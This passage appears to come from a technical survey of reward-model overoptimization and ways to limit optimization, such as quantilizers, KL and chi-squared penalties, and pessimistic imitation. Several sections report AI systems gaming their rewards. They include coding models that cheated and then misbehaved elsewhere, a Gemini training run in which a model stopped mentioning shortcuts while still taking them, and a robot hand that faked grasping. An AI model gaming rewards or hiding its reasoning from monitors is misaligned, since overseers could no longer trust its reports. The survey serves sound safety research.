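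Their simulation of a recommender system shows how such a dependence might arise. A program recommends content for 100 rounds and adjusts to the user's feedback, while the content gradually changes what the user wants. The proxy accurately captures the user's original taste but underestimates how quickly that taste shifts. Across 100,000 randomly chosen settings of the program, the proxy had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction. The highest true score was 56,539, but the setting with the highest proxy score had a true score of 986.

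*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) defines the regimes by what happens to true value as selection gets stronger. In the benign regime, true value still approaches its maximum, even though its correlation with the proxy disappears among the top answers. In the weak regime, it stays below some level short of the maximum, and in the strong regime, it approaches its minimum. The power-law case above is weak by these definitions, because true value returns to 0.5 rather than approaching its minimum of 0.

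Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that strong optimization is benign, even when value and error are correlated, if the two together follow a bell-shaped distribution and value varies more than error. With heavy-tailed errors, dependence between value and error can reverse the usual pattern, in which heavier tails do more harm. In their example, outcomes with low true value tend to have large errors, and true value falls towards zero as selection gets stronger. It falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, because a large error is then a more reliable sign of a bad outcome.

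In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) apply these results to general-purpose AI. They argue that the strong regime is a plausible default because a proxy leaves many dimensions of human preferences unconstrained, and the error can grow along any of them. They also argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance without a mathematical description of true value, and conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimization.

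Their claim about the default goes further than the theorems, which cover only particular distributions. Many unconstrained dimensions alone don't produce a heavy tail, because the sum of many small, independent errors approaches a bell curve. A heavy tail usually requires a few errors that can be enormous, or feedback like the recommender's. The case for a limit is stronger because it requires only uncertainty about the tail, and ordinary testing leaves much of that uncertainty unresolved.

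### How much information does a safe specification need?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* calculates how much information about true value a proxy must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximize it, and the calculation assumes nothing about tails. The designer fixes the proxy in advance, and the proxy scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. The agent then learns how the world works and finds the policy with the highest expected proxy score.

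An untrained robot that moves at random will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary reward is far more dangerous, because it can rearrange the world to suit a goal unrelated to what people want. The paper calls a result catastrophic if its expected value is below a threshold chosen between the values of these two outcomes. For example, an agent that manages an electricity grid might reduce the number of recorded outages by loosening the safety limits that trigger shutdowns, and so risk a huge blackout.

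The theorem states that avoiding catastrophe takes at least this many bits of information about true value:

rarity factor × attainability factor.

The rarity factor depends on how rarely an arbitrary goal leads to an acceptable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over all the ways the world might turn out. The attainability factor is 1 divided by the highest attainability of any outcome.

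A simple case shows why the two factors multiply. Suppose every outcome is either safe, with a value of 1, or unsafe, with a value of 0, and only one in a hundred is safe. Only one outcome in a million is attainable, and the designer doesn't know which ones. We can picture this as a million groups of outcomes, only one of which is attainable. The agent chooses the outcome with the highest proxy score in that group. For the agent to be safe half the time, the highest-scoring outcome must be safe in half of the groups.

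Without any information, a group's favourite is safe 1% of the time. Raising this to 50% takes at least

0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.33 bits.

In this model, learning about one group reveals nothing about the others, so the designer has to supply 2.33 bits for each of the million groups. That is about 2.3 million bits, or 291 kilobytes, about the size of 50,000 words of plain text. A person's choice between two options supplies at most one bit, so a designer who relied only on such choices would need at least 2.3 million of them. Collecting that many would be expensive but possible, and human writing also provides information about what people value. But the theorem gives only a minimum, so a proxy with this much information could still be unsafe.

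The minimum becomes prohibitive only under much more extreme assumptions. The table keeps the safety threshold at 0.5 and changes the other two numbers.

| Value achieved with an arbitrary goal | Attainability | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in a million | 291 kilobytes |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million | 2.4 megabytes |
| 0.01 | 1 in a million billion | 291 terabytes |
| 2^(−8 trillion) | 1 in a million | 500,000 terabytes |

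Attainability matters much more than rarity, because the rarity factor grows only logarithmically. Making safe outcomes ten billion times rarer multiplies the minimum by about eight, while making outcomes ten billion times less attainable multiplies it by ten billion.

The paper argues that real cases are extreme. For a coding agent, an outcome is a complete record of future requests, data and logs, and the paper suggests that specifying one might take terabytes. The designer would also need to specify millions or billions of alternatives, since any particular record will probably be unattainable. But picking out a safe record can take far less information than describing an exact one. If one record in a trillion is safe, 40 bits are enough, however long the records are. The rarity factor reaches terabytes only if about eight trillion yes-or-no details all have to be right. If most details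 of the future don't affect safety, the requirement is far smaller.

### Learning about one outcome from another

The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that knows a 60-minute blackout is bad can infer nothing about a 61-minute one. In reality, similar outcomes tend to have similar values, which is the only reason people can teach an AI system from examples.

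*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* acknowledges this limitation and partly relaxes the assumption. A second theorem groups outcomes into known categories. Outcomes in the same category have the same value, but knowing one category's value gives no information about another's. The formula is the same except that it uses the attainability of whole categories, which can be much higher than that of single outcomes. If the most attainable category has an attainability of one in a thousand, the minimum in the example falls from 291 kilobytes to 291 bytes.

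The paper argues that categories would probably help less than this in practice. It considers a world without chance events and assumes that if one outcome in a category is attainable, all the others are too. A category is then no more attainable than a single outcome, so the minimum doesn't fall.

That assumption fails for some of the most important categories, such as the set of all futures in which the grid agent changes nothing. In any particular world, only one of these futures is attainable, because the weather and the customers' demands determine the rest of the record. But every world allows one of them, so the category as a whole is always attainable. The attainability factor is then 1, and the minimum falls to a few bits.

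A specification that ranked this category highest would avoid catastrophe, although the agent would be useless. The proxy would also have to recognize the category correctly in every world. If the proxy relied on the grid's logs, an agent that could edit them might change the grid and still get the score for leaving it alone.

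## How far have learned reward models been optimized before results got worse?

People can't score every answer in a large search, so researchers who study how reward models fail usually replace the people with another model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, established this approach in 2022. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and treated its scores as true value. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing. Finally, they optimized a language model against each proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

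With both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, the gold score rose and then fell. Larger proxies reached higher peaks. More data also helped, although no proxy learned much from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on the same comparisons four times did not change the gold score, but training on four times as many distinct comparisons improved it substantially.

The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, although the larger model gained less from optimization. Only two sizes were compared, so this is weak evidence that the limit on optimization depends on the proxy and not on the system that optimizes it.

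### The two curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas describe the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The coefficient α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how soon the decline takes over. Both must be fitted separately for each method and proxy. The researchers found the formulas by trial and error. But they chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10.

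As an invented case, suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n.

| d | KL divergence | Answers sampled (n) | Gain in true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 |
| 5 | 25 | 196 billion | −1.25 |

True value peaks at 147 samples. By 24 million samples the gain has fallen to zero, and beyond that the result is worse than taking the base policy's first answer. With this formula, the gain always reaches zero at twice the d of the peak, or four times the KL divergence, whatever the coefficients. Because n grows exponentially with KL divergence, the two points are far apart in samples. Drawing 1,000 answers instead of 147 loses only about 5% of the maximum gain.

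The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly. If α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 at a KL divergence of 7.4 and falls to zero at a divergence of 55.

Light-tailed errors independent of true value can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extremal failure, and they interpret β as a measure of how quickly the proxy becomes unreliable as answers move away from its training data. β decreased smoothly as the proxies got larger, which suggests that larger proxies stayed accurate further from the base policy.

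### Is distance a domain parameter?

A developer can measure d without knowing anything about true value, and for best-of-n can calculate it from n alone. If they also know the coefficients, they can use d to tell whether further optimization will help.

The coefficients α and β are hard to find because a developer has to measure true value at several distances, including some where the proxy is already going wrong. A clockmaker, by contrast, can calculate a pendulum's error in advance. The gold model makes these measurements easy in an experiment, but nobody has a gold model for what people actually value.

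The same d can also correspond to different amounts of improvement or harm. Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n to raise the gold score, and also to lower it. KL divergence counts every change in a policy, so a model that merely starts writing "don't" for "do not" moves away from its base policy without getting better or worse. A change that exploits a flaw in the proxy may do great harm at a small KL divergence. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare methods. The two methods' gold scores were more similar when compared at equal proxy scores, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

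So d works as a domain parameter only for a specific combination of proxy, training data, base policy and method. A developer who changes any of these needs a new curve. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may also break down if a model becomes able to manipulate the proxy deliberately, which the models of 2022 couldn't do, so even an unchanged setup could behave unexpectedly.

Developers can also increase the gain by splitting optimization into k rounds, collecting new comparisons and training a new proxy for each. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the final gain increases by βd ln k. In the reinforcement learning example above, four rounds would raise the gain from 1.36 to 3.24 at the same total distance. Because the increase is logarithmic in k, each extra round adds less than the one before. In later work, Wang and colleagues also report that retraining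 slowed overoptimization but the gains shrank from round to round.

### How much optimization a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the coefficients depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one for the peak. In their mathematical model, the true values of answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all answers suits any given prompt. A developer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of K. The average gain can't exceed either of these limits:

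σ√(2K) and σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

The second limit exists because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and provide no information about the rest. About 2pM of those answers suit the prompt, and the best of N draws from a bell curve is roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average when N is large. If p is 0.01, 600 comparisons support a gain of at most 2.3 standard deviations, and 300,000 support at most 4.2. The two limits are equal at a KL divergence of 2.6 in the first case and 8.7 in the second. Moving further from the base policy can't increase the maximum gain, so how far it makes sense to move depends on how much data the proxy was trained on.

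To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and evaluated them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 57% for a straight line in M. The pattern persisted when they added noise that reversed about a third of the comparisons, and when they replaced best-of-n with a calculation that imitates reinforcement learning under a KL penalty.

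The experiment is better evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. A curve based on ln M, without the square root, accounted for 99.0% in the same test and did slightly better than the square-root curve when comparisons were noisy. The square root's advantage was clearer with the larger proxies. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human judgements, and with actual training of the language model, to future work.

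Their theory also doesn't predict a fall in true value. The ideal proxy in their proofs scores each answer at its expected true value given the comparisons, and maximizing it can be useless but never harmful on average. Real reward models can do worse because they give confident scores to answers unlike any in their data.

### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Some developers skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) rearranges the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty to calculate the scores implied by any trained policy. An answer's implied score is proportional to ln(new probability / base probability), apart from a constant for each prompt. DPO adjusts the policy's probabilities until the implied scores predict which answers people preferred.

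Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that DPO doesn't avoid overoptimization, even though it never searches for answers that a reward model scores highly. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize forum posts, using DPO and two related methods. They tried seven strengths of the KL constraint and used GPT-4 to compare the results with summaries from the dataset.

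Quality again rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. When the constraint was loose, most runs peaked after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately. The largest declined little or not at all under one of the three methods, IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the preferred answer and the other.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how little the training objective constrains the policy. The objective depends only on the answers in the comparisons, so many policies satisfy it about equally well, including some that shift probability towards answers nobody compared. Weaker models also relied more on simple features such as length, but correcting for length didn't prevent overoptimization.

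The reinforcement learning curve fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. However, a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well. The rise and fall therefore seems more general than either formula, and a good fit to one doesn't show which will hold beyond the measured range.

The researchers also could not have predicted the quality of the summaries from ordinary tests. With DPO, how accurately the implied scores picked the preferred answer had almost no correlation with summary quality.

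### Errors that help

One reason accuracy predicts so little is that the effect of an error depends on which answers the system is likely to produce. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sort errors into harmful, harmless and helpful ones for policy gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models. These methods make answers more likely when they score above the policy's current average. In the simplest version of the theory, each answer has a weight, its probability is proportional to e^weight, and the weight changes at the rate

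probability × (score − average score).

A common answer that is slightly better than average can therefore gain weight much faster than a rare excellent one. The last two columns of the following invented example give the initial rates of change.

| Answer | Base probability | True value | Rate when trained on true value | Rate if the mediocre answer scores 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1% | 1 | 0.007 | 0.010 |
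| Mediocre | 49% | 0.5 | 0.120 | −0.005 |
| Worthless | 50% | 0 | −0.128 | −0.005 |

Training on true value at first makes the policy give the mediocre answer nearly every time, and the excellent answer becomes even rarer. Training until the policy gives the excellent answer half the time takes more than ten times as long as it would with the incorrect score. Shang and colleagues prove that such a delay can be arbitrarily long.

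But the helpful error does harm if training stops early. In this example, training on true value quickly raises the average from about 0.25 to nearly 0.5, while training on the incorrect score leaves it near 0.25 until the excellent answer takes over.

Errors about answers that score below the initial average are usually harmless, because training makes those answers less likely. The exception is an excellent answer that the proxy scores too low. Errors about very improbable answers are also harmless at first, but the theorem guarantees this only for answers whose base probability is below a limit that shrinks exponentially with training time. The result is therefore compatible with the earlier examples in which a rare, overrated answer ruins a long best-of-n search, though the theorem doesn't cover that method.

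A reward model can do harm by giving a bad answer the highest score, or even a middling score when it deserves a low one. In the second case, if the bad answer is common, the policy may shift towards it and take longer to reach better ones.

The theory assumes a single prompt, a simple kind of policy, and exact calculation of each training step. Shang and colleagues also tested its implications on real language models. They adjusted the usual measure of a reward model's accuracy to weight each error by its expected harm, and the new measures typically predicted the results of training better. Their correlation with those results was still weak in some cases.

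They found a similar effect with automatically checked rewards, such as tests for computer code. A developer might give partial credit to a program that passes some of the tests, to guide the model towards a full solution. Partial credit looks more informative than rewarding only fully correct programs, but it can make training worse if the base policy produces partly correct programs much more often than correct ones, because the model may keep producing those.

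### Effects outside the score

A curve of true value against distance includes only what the gold score measures, but optimizing a checked reward can have effects elsewhere. Golechha, Black and Bloom's *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which language models that learned to cheat on the rewards for coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated tests. A gold score for code quality would not have measured this misbehavior.

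Optimization can also damage the evidence that people use to notice a problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and not part of any production model.

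During the run, features of the model's solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common, while words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have concluded that it was improving. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

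In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of shortcuts were about as frequent at the end as at the beginning. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the mentions to stop. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts, because the quoted passage doesn't show whether shortcuts also increased in the comparison run.

The case is an example of causal failure. Before the penalty, a mention of a shortcut was a useful sign that the model had taken one. The model could avoid the penalty by dropping the mention while still taking the shortcut, so developers accidentally optimized against the sign and made it less reliable. Measuring KL divergence alone would not have revealed this, because a policy can move the same distance by taking fewer shortcuts or by hiding them.

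### What a gold model can't show about human values

In an experiment with a gold model, that model's scores define true value, so researchers can measure regret exactly, but only relative to another reward model. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment doesn't cover a second gap, between people's judgements and what they really want. They mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. A gold model that imitated those judgements perfectly would have given the trick a high score.

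The gold model and the proxies may also make the same mistakes, particularly if they have similar designs and training data. If both overrate long answers, for example, the gold score would keep rising after people had begun to find the answers tedious, and the fitted curve would put the peak too late. If the gold model instead makes its own errors on strange answers, its score may fall where people would see no decline. Readers can't distinguish either error from a real change in quality by looking at the curve, and both become more likely far from the base policy, where the gold model has little relevant training data.

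A gold model is also simpler than the people it replaces. It gives every answer one fixed score, whereas people disagree with one another, change their minds after reflection, and sometimes have no settled view about an unfamiliar case. Adding random noise to the comparisons, as Aouad and colleagues did, imitates careless judgement but not moral disagreement, because the comparisons are still based on a single correct ranking.

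## Can optimization be limited to the cases where the specification holds?

Without a gold model, developers can't measure where true value starts to fall. They can still keep a system close to behaviour they already trust, on the assumption that the specification is most accurate there. How well this works depends on how they measure closeness and on whether that behaviour deserves their trust.

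### Choosing at random from the top few per cent

A quantilizer ranks the actions of a base policy by proxy score and picks one at random from the top few per cent, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes in *New paper* (2015). Jessica Taylor devised it at MIRI for goals that leave out something people care about. A developer can approximate a 1% quantilizer with a language model by drawing 1,000 answers and choosing one of the ten highest-scoring at random.

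If the quantilizer picks from the top share q, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy. Expected harm is the sum of each action's probability times its harm, so it can't rise by more than a factor of 1/q either. If the base policy causes a disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 1% causes one at most one time in ten thousand, even if the proxy ranks every disastrous action at the top.

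Best-of-n has a similar limit, because drawing 100 answers makes any particular answer at most 100 times as likely to appear as it would be in a single draw. But Taylor proved that no method with the same guarantee gets a higher average proxy score than a quantilizer. If scores follow a standard bell curve, best-of-100 averages 2.5 and a 1% quantilizer averages 2.7.

Lowering q raises the score but weakens the guarantee. In the following example, scores again follow a standard bell curve, and the base policy causes an average of 0.001 units of harm that the proxy doesn't measure.

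| Top share q | Average proxy score | Largest possible average harm | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the base policy) | 0 | 0.001 | −0.001 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 0.01 | 1.7 |
| 1% | 2.7 | 0.1 | 2.6 |
| 0.1% | 3.4 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 0.01% | 4.0 | 10 | −6.0 |

A q of about 0.3% gives the best guarantee here. To find this value, a developer needs to know the average uncounted harm the base policy does, but not which actions cause it. This average is much easier to estimate than a uniform error, although records of ordinary behaviour may not include a very rare disaster.

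A quantilizer is unlikely to do something its base policy almost never does unless q is very small. If people would find a cure for a disease one time in a trillion, q has to be about one in a trillion before a cure becomes likely. The limit on harm is then useless unless the base policy's disasters are even rarer.

The base policy also has to be safe. Suppose one employee in 200 would falsify the accounts, and falsified accounts get the highest score. A 1% quantilizer with the employees' behaviour as its base policy would falsify the accounts half the time.

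### When the guarantee fails

The original guarantee assumes that whatever the proxy omits can only make an action worse, a condition that *When to use quantilization* states explicitly. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens without this condition. Suppose the base policy chooses between two actions with equal probability. The proxy underrates one by 100 and overrates the other by 100, so its errors average zero. If the overrated action has the higher proxy score, a 50% quantilizer always picks it and gets 100 less than that score. When such errors have no limit in either direction, only copying the base policy exactly is guaranteed not to do much worse than its proxy score.

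Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with flawed proxies. One proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, so an ordinary optimizer learned to fall over. Another was the score in a pinball game, where a player can collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers were neural networks that imitated only the highest-scoring human demonstrations.

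Quantilizers did better than the optimizers in all three tasks. Compared with networks that imitated all the demonstrations, a 1% quantilizer did much better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse at the other two tasks, including pinball, the only one of the three where the theoretical guarantee applied. The guarantee covers an exact quantilizer, and a network trained on a few hundred games only approximates one. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, one reply said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

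Harm can also build up over many decisions. If each decision has a one in ten thousand chance of disaster, ten thousand decisions will cause about one disaster on average. The result is worse if a disaster takes several steps. Suppose it takes three unusual actions in a row, each with a 1% chance under the base policy. The base policy would complete the sequence one time in a million, but a 1% quantilizer that chooses each action separately may complete it every time.

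Developers could avoid this by quantilizing whole plans instead of single actions, but they would lose most of the benefit. Suppose a plan has 1,000 steps whose scores are independent and follow a standard bell curve. Choosing each step from its own top 1% gives an average score of 2.7 per step, while choosing from the top 1% of whole plans gives only 0.08. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to long series of decisions and provides an efficient algorithm, but it assumes that the costs of separate decisions are independent, which they are not in the three-step disaster.

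### The policy that a KL penalty produces

Language model developers more often use a KL penalty of strength β. The first section gave the form of the best policy under this penalty, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation.

Let π(y) be the new probability of answer y, π₀(y) its base probability and s(y) its score. The quantity to maximize is

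Σ π(y)s(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where the probabilities π(y) must add up to one. A Lagrange multiplier λ enforces that condition. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

s(y) − β(ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Since β and λ are the same for every answer, ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) equals s(y)/β plus a constant. Therefore

π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(s(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proves that this is the only best policy, because any other falls short by β times its KL divergence from this one.

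*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes the formula as a Bayesian update. The base policy is the prior, and the score is evidence about which answers are good. An answer with zero probability under the base policy therefore still has zero probability after the update.

If all scores lie between 0 and 1, Z is at least 1, so no answer becomes more than e^(1/β) times as likely. That limit is about 22,000 when β is 0.1 and nearly 500 million when β is 0.05. It is the same kind of limit as a quantilizer's 1/q. If scores have no upper limit, neither does the factor by which an answer can become more likely, which is why the penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed.

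### Penalizing unfamiliar situations

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from how designers choose a proxy. A designer who wants to shorten commutes might reward a few self-driving cars for raising the average speed of traffic, because speed and short commutes are correlated when people drive normally. An optimizer can raise the average speed by parking the self-driving cars on the entrance ramps, so that highway traffic flows freely while drivers behind the parked cars wait indefinitely.

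They therefore call a reward a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Suppose doctors normally prescribe dose 1 of the drug from the first section. A system that prescribes dose 15 has passed the best dose, but by this definition it isn't reward hacking, because the patient's benefit rises from 0.95 to 3.75. A system that prescribes dose 20 is reward hacking, because the benefit falls from 0.95 to zero.

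The definition leads to a guarantee. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward. A new policy can exploit this error only by visiting some situations more often than the base policy does. The most it can gain is the square root of its chi-squared divergence, written χ². To compute χ², take the ratio of new to base frequency for each situation and action, average these ratios over the new policy's behaviour, and subtract one. It follows that

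true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r.

If the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of r = 0.9 under the reference policy, and the new policy's χ² divergence from that policy is 1, a proxy gain of 0.8 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.4, but at χ² = 4 it does not guarantee any true gain. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore propose maximizing the proxy minus a penalty proportional to the square root of χ². If the proxy gain exceeds the penalty given by their bound, the true reward must have improved.

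Developers can estimate r by measuring true reward in ordinary cases, so they don't need to know how the proxy behaves in strange ones. But an extremely bad event that almost never happens under the base policy can greatly affect the true correlation without appearing in the sample.

Laidlaw and colleagues depart from the usual KL penalty in two ways. First, they compare the situations a policy reaches as well as the actions it takes. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step takes similar actions, but the patient's blood sugar gradually moves far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost every penalty based only on actions fails to give a guarantee like theirs. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that answers a single question but can differ greatly for a system that takes many steps.

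Second, χ² penalizes large increases in probability much more heavily than KL divergence does. The table again uses a disaster with a base probability of one in a million. For each of three distance measures, it gives the highest chance of disaster under any policy at least as close to the base policy as a 1% quantilizer is.

| Measure | Distance of a 1% quantilizer | Highest chance of disaster at that distance |
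|---|---|---|
| Largest increase in any probability | 100-fold | 0.01% |
| χ² divergence | 99 | 1% |
| KL divergence | 4.6 | 38% |

A KL limit gives little protection against rare disasters unless it is very tight. Even a limit of 1 allows a nearly 10% chance of disaster.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested these penalties in five settings. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs (higher is better). In the chatbot setting, they used a larger reward model as a substitute for true reward.

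| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Diabetes treatment (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

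Without a penalty, every system did much worse than its base policy. The KL penalty on actions prevented this but brought almost no improvement in the pandemic and diabetes settings. The χ² penalty improved on the base policy in all five settings, though in the pandemic setting it scored far below the −2.65 of a policy trained on the true reward.

These figures are for the best strength of each penalty, which the researchers needed the true reward to identify. A developer would have to choose a strength without knowing the true reward. The χ² penalty worked over a wider range of strengths, so a poor choice does less harm. But it is harder to apply because the divergence can't be calculated directly in a complex environment. The researchers estimated it by training a second network to distinguish situations the new policy encounters from those the base policy encounters.

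### Stopping before any plausible value falls

Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from the geometry of policies. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates measure how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in which the total reward increases.

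If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, an optimizer that starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction increases both at first. When it reaches a face, it can only move along that face. The new direction still increases the proxy, but it may be more than 90° from the true reward, in which case the true reward falls.

If a developer knows that the angle between the proxy and true rewards is at most θ, they can calculate when further optimization could lower the true reward. An optimizer moving at an angle φ to the proxy reward increases it at cos φ times the maximum rate. The angle between its movement and the true reward may be as large as φ + θ, so the true reward can fall only if φ + θ exceeds 90°, which happens when cos φ is less than sin θ. The optimizer should therefore stop when the proxy reward's rate of increase drops below sin θ times the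 maximum. This threshold is 17% of the maximum rate for θ = 10° and 50% for θ = 30°.

With the correct angle, the rule prevented every fall in true reward in Karwowski and colleagues' experiments. But it stops optimization as soon as some possible true reward within that angle could fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. On average, the rule lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, and it lost less when the angle was small. Without the rule, true reward would have fallen in only about a fifth of the experiments. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the rule when avoiding a fall is essential. They also suggest collecting more information about the true reward when the rule stops optimization.

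The rule uses the angle as an error estimate to calculate a limit on optimization. If the developer underestimates the angle, the result can be as bad as without the rule. Expert judgements of the true reward can help to estimate the angle. The developer also needs to know how often a policy takes each action in each situation, which takes a lot of resources to estimate in a large environment.

### When the trusted policy is an imitation

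The base policy of a language model is usually a network that learned to predict human writing. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy can stay close to this network without acting like the people the network imitates.

Suppose people never take some action, but the imitation takes it one time in a thousand. The imitation is excellent by the usual standard, since the KL divergence from the people to the imitation is only 0.001. A new policy that copies the imitation exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes does what they never do. An optimizer limited to a KL divergence of 1 from the imitation could take the action 22% of the time.

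An imitator gives such actions some probability because it has too little evidence to exclude them. Cohen and colleagues prove that even an ideal imitator does this, one that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives more weight to simpler ones. For any hypothesis that fits the data, there is a variant in which people behave the same way until some event first happens, and then do whatever maximizes the reward. The data can't count against the variant, because the event has never happened.

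If describing the variant takes 100 extra bits, the imitator gives it at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the original hypothesis. An optimizer can wait for the event and then switch to maximizing reward, with a total KL divergence of about 100 bits however long it then acts. Over a million decisions, that averages 0.0001 bits per decision, which would look negligible to a developer who monitored each decision separately.

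More training data helps very little. It makes new events slightly harder to describe, but the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous training datasets.

They also tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an openly available language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and was rewarded for how positive the student's replies sounded. Mixtral played the student and was also the base policy. The agent's KL limit for a whole conversation was either 10 or 20.

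With a KL limit of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student also said nothing, and the reward model scored an empty reply as neutral, which was safer than risking a negative score. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing added almost nothing to the divergence. With a limit of 10, the teacher moved toward the same behavior, with less success. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of conversations, it chose the original model over the agent with the limit of 10 in 85% of cases, and over the agent with the limit of 20 in 89%.

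A limit of 10 permits behaviour that the base policy would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to a student's remarks. If so, the agent stayed within the limit when compared with the base policy, which imitates people, but exceeded it when compared with real people. The experiment supports the mechanism, but the failure was mild and there were only a few training runs, so it doesn't show that a capable system would behave catastrophically.

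Their remedy is to replace the imitator with a pessimistic one, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it. Suppose three hypotheses give an action probabilities of 20%, 10% and 0%, and give the only alternative 80%, 90% and 100%. The pessimistic imitator assigns 0% to the first action and 80% to the second, and uses the remaining 20% to ask a person for help. If one of the plausible hypotheses is true, the imitator never overestimates how likely people are to take an action. A policy within a given KL divergence of the imitator is then at least as close to people's actual behavior.

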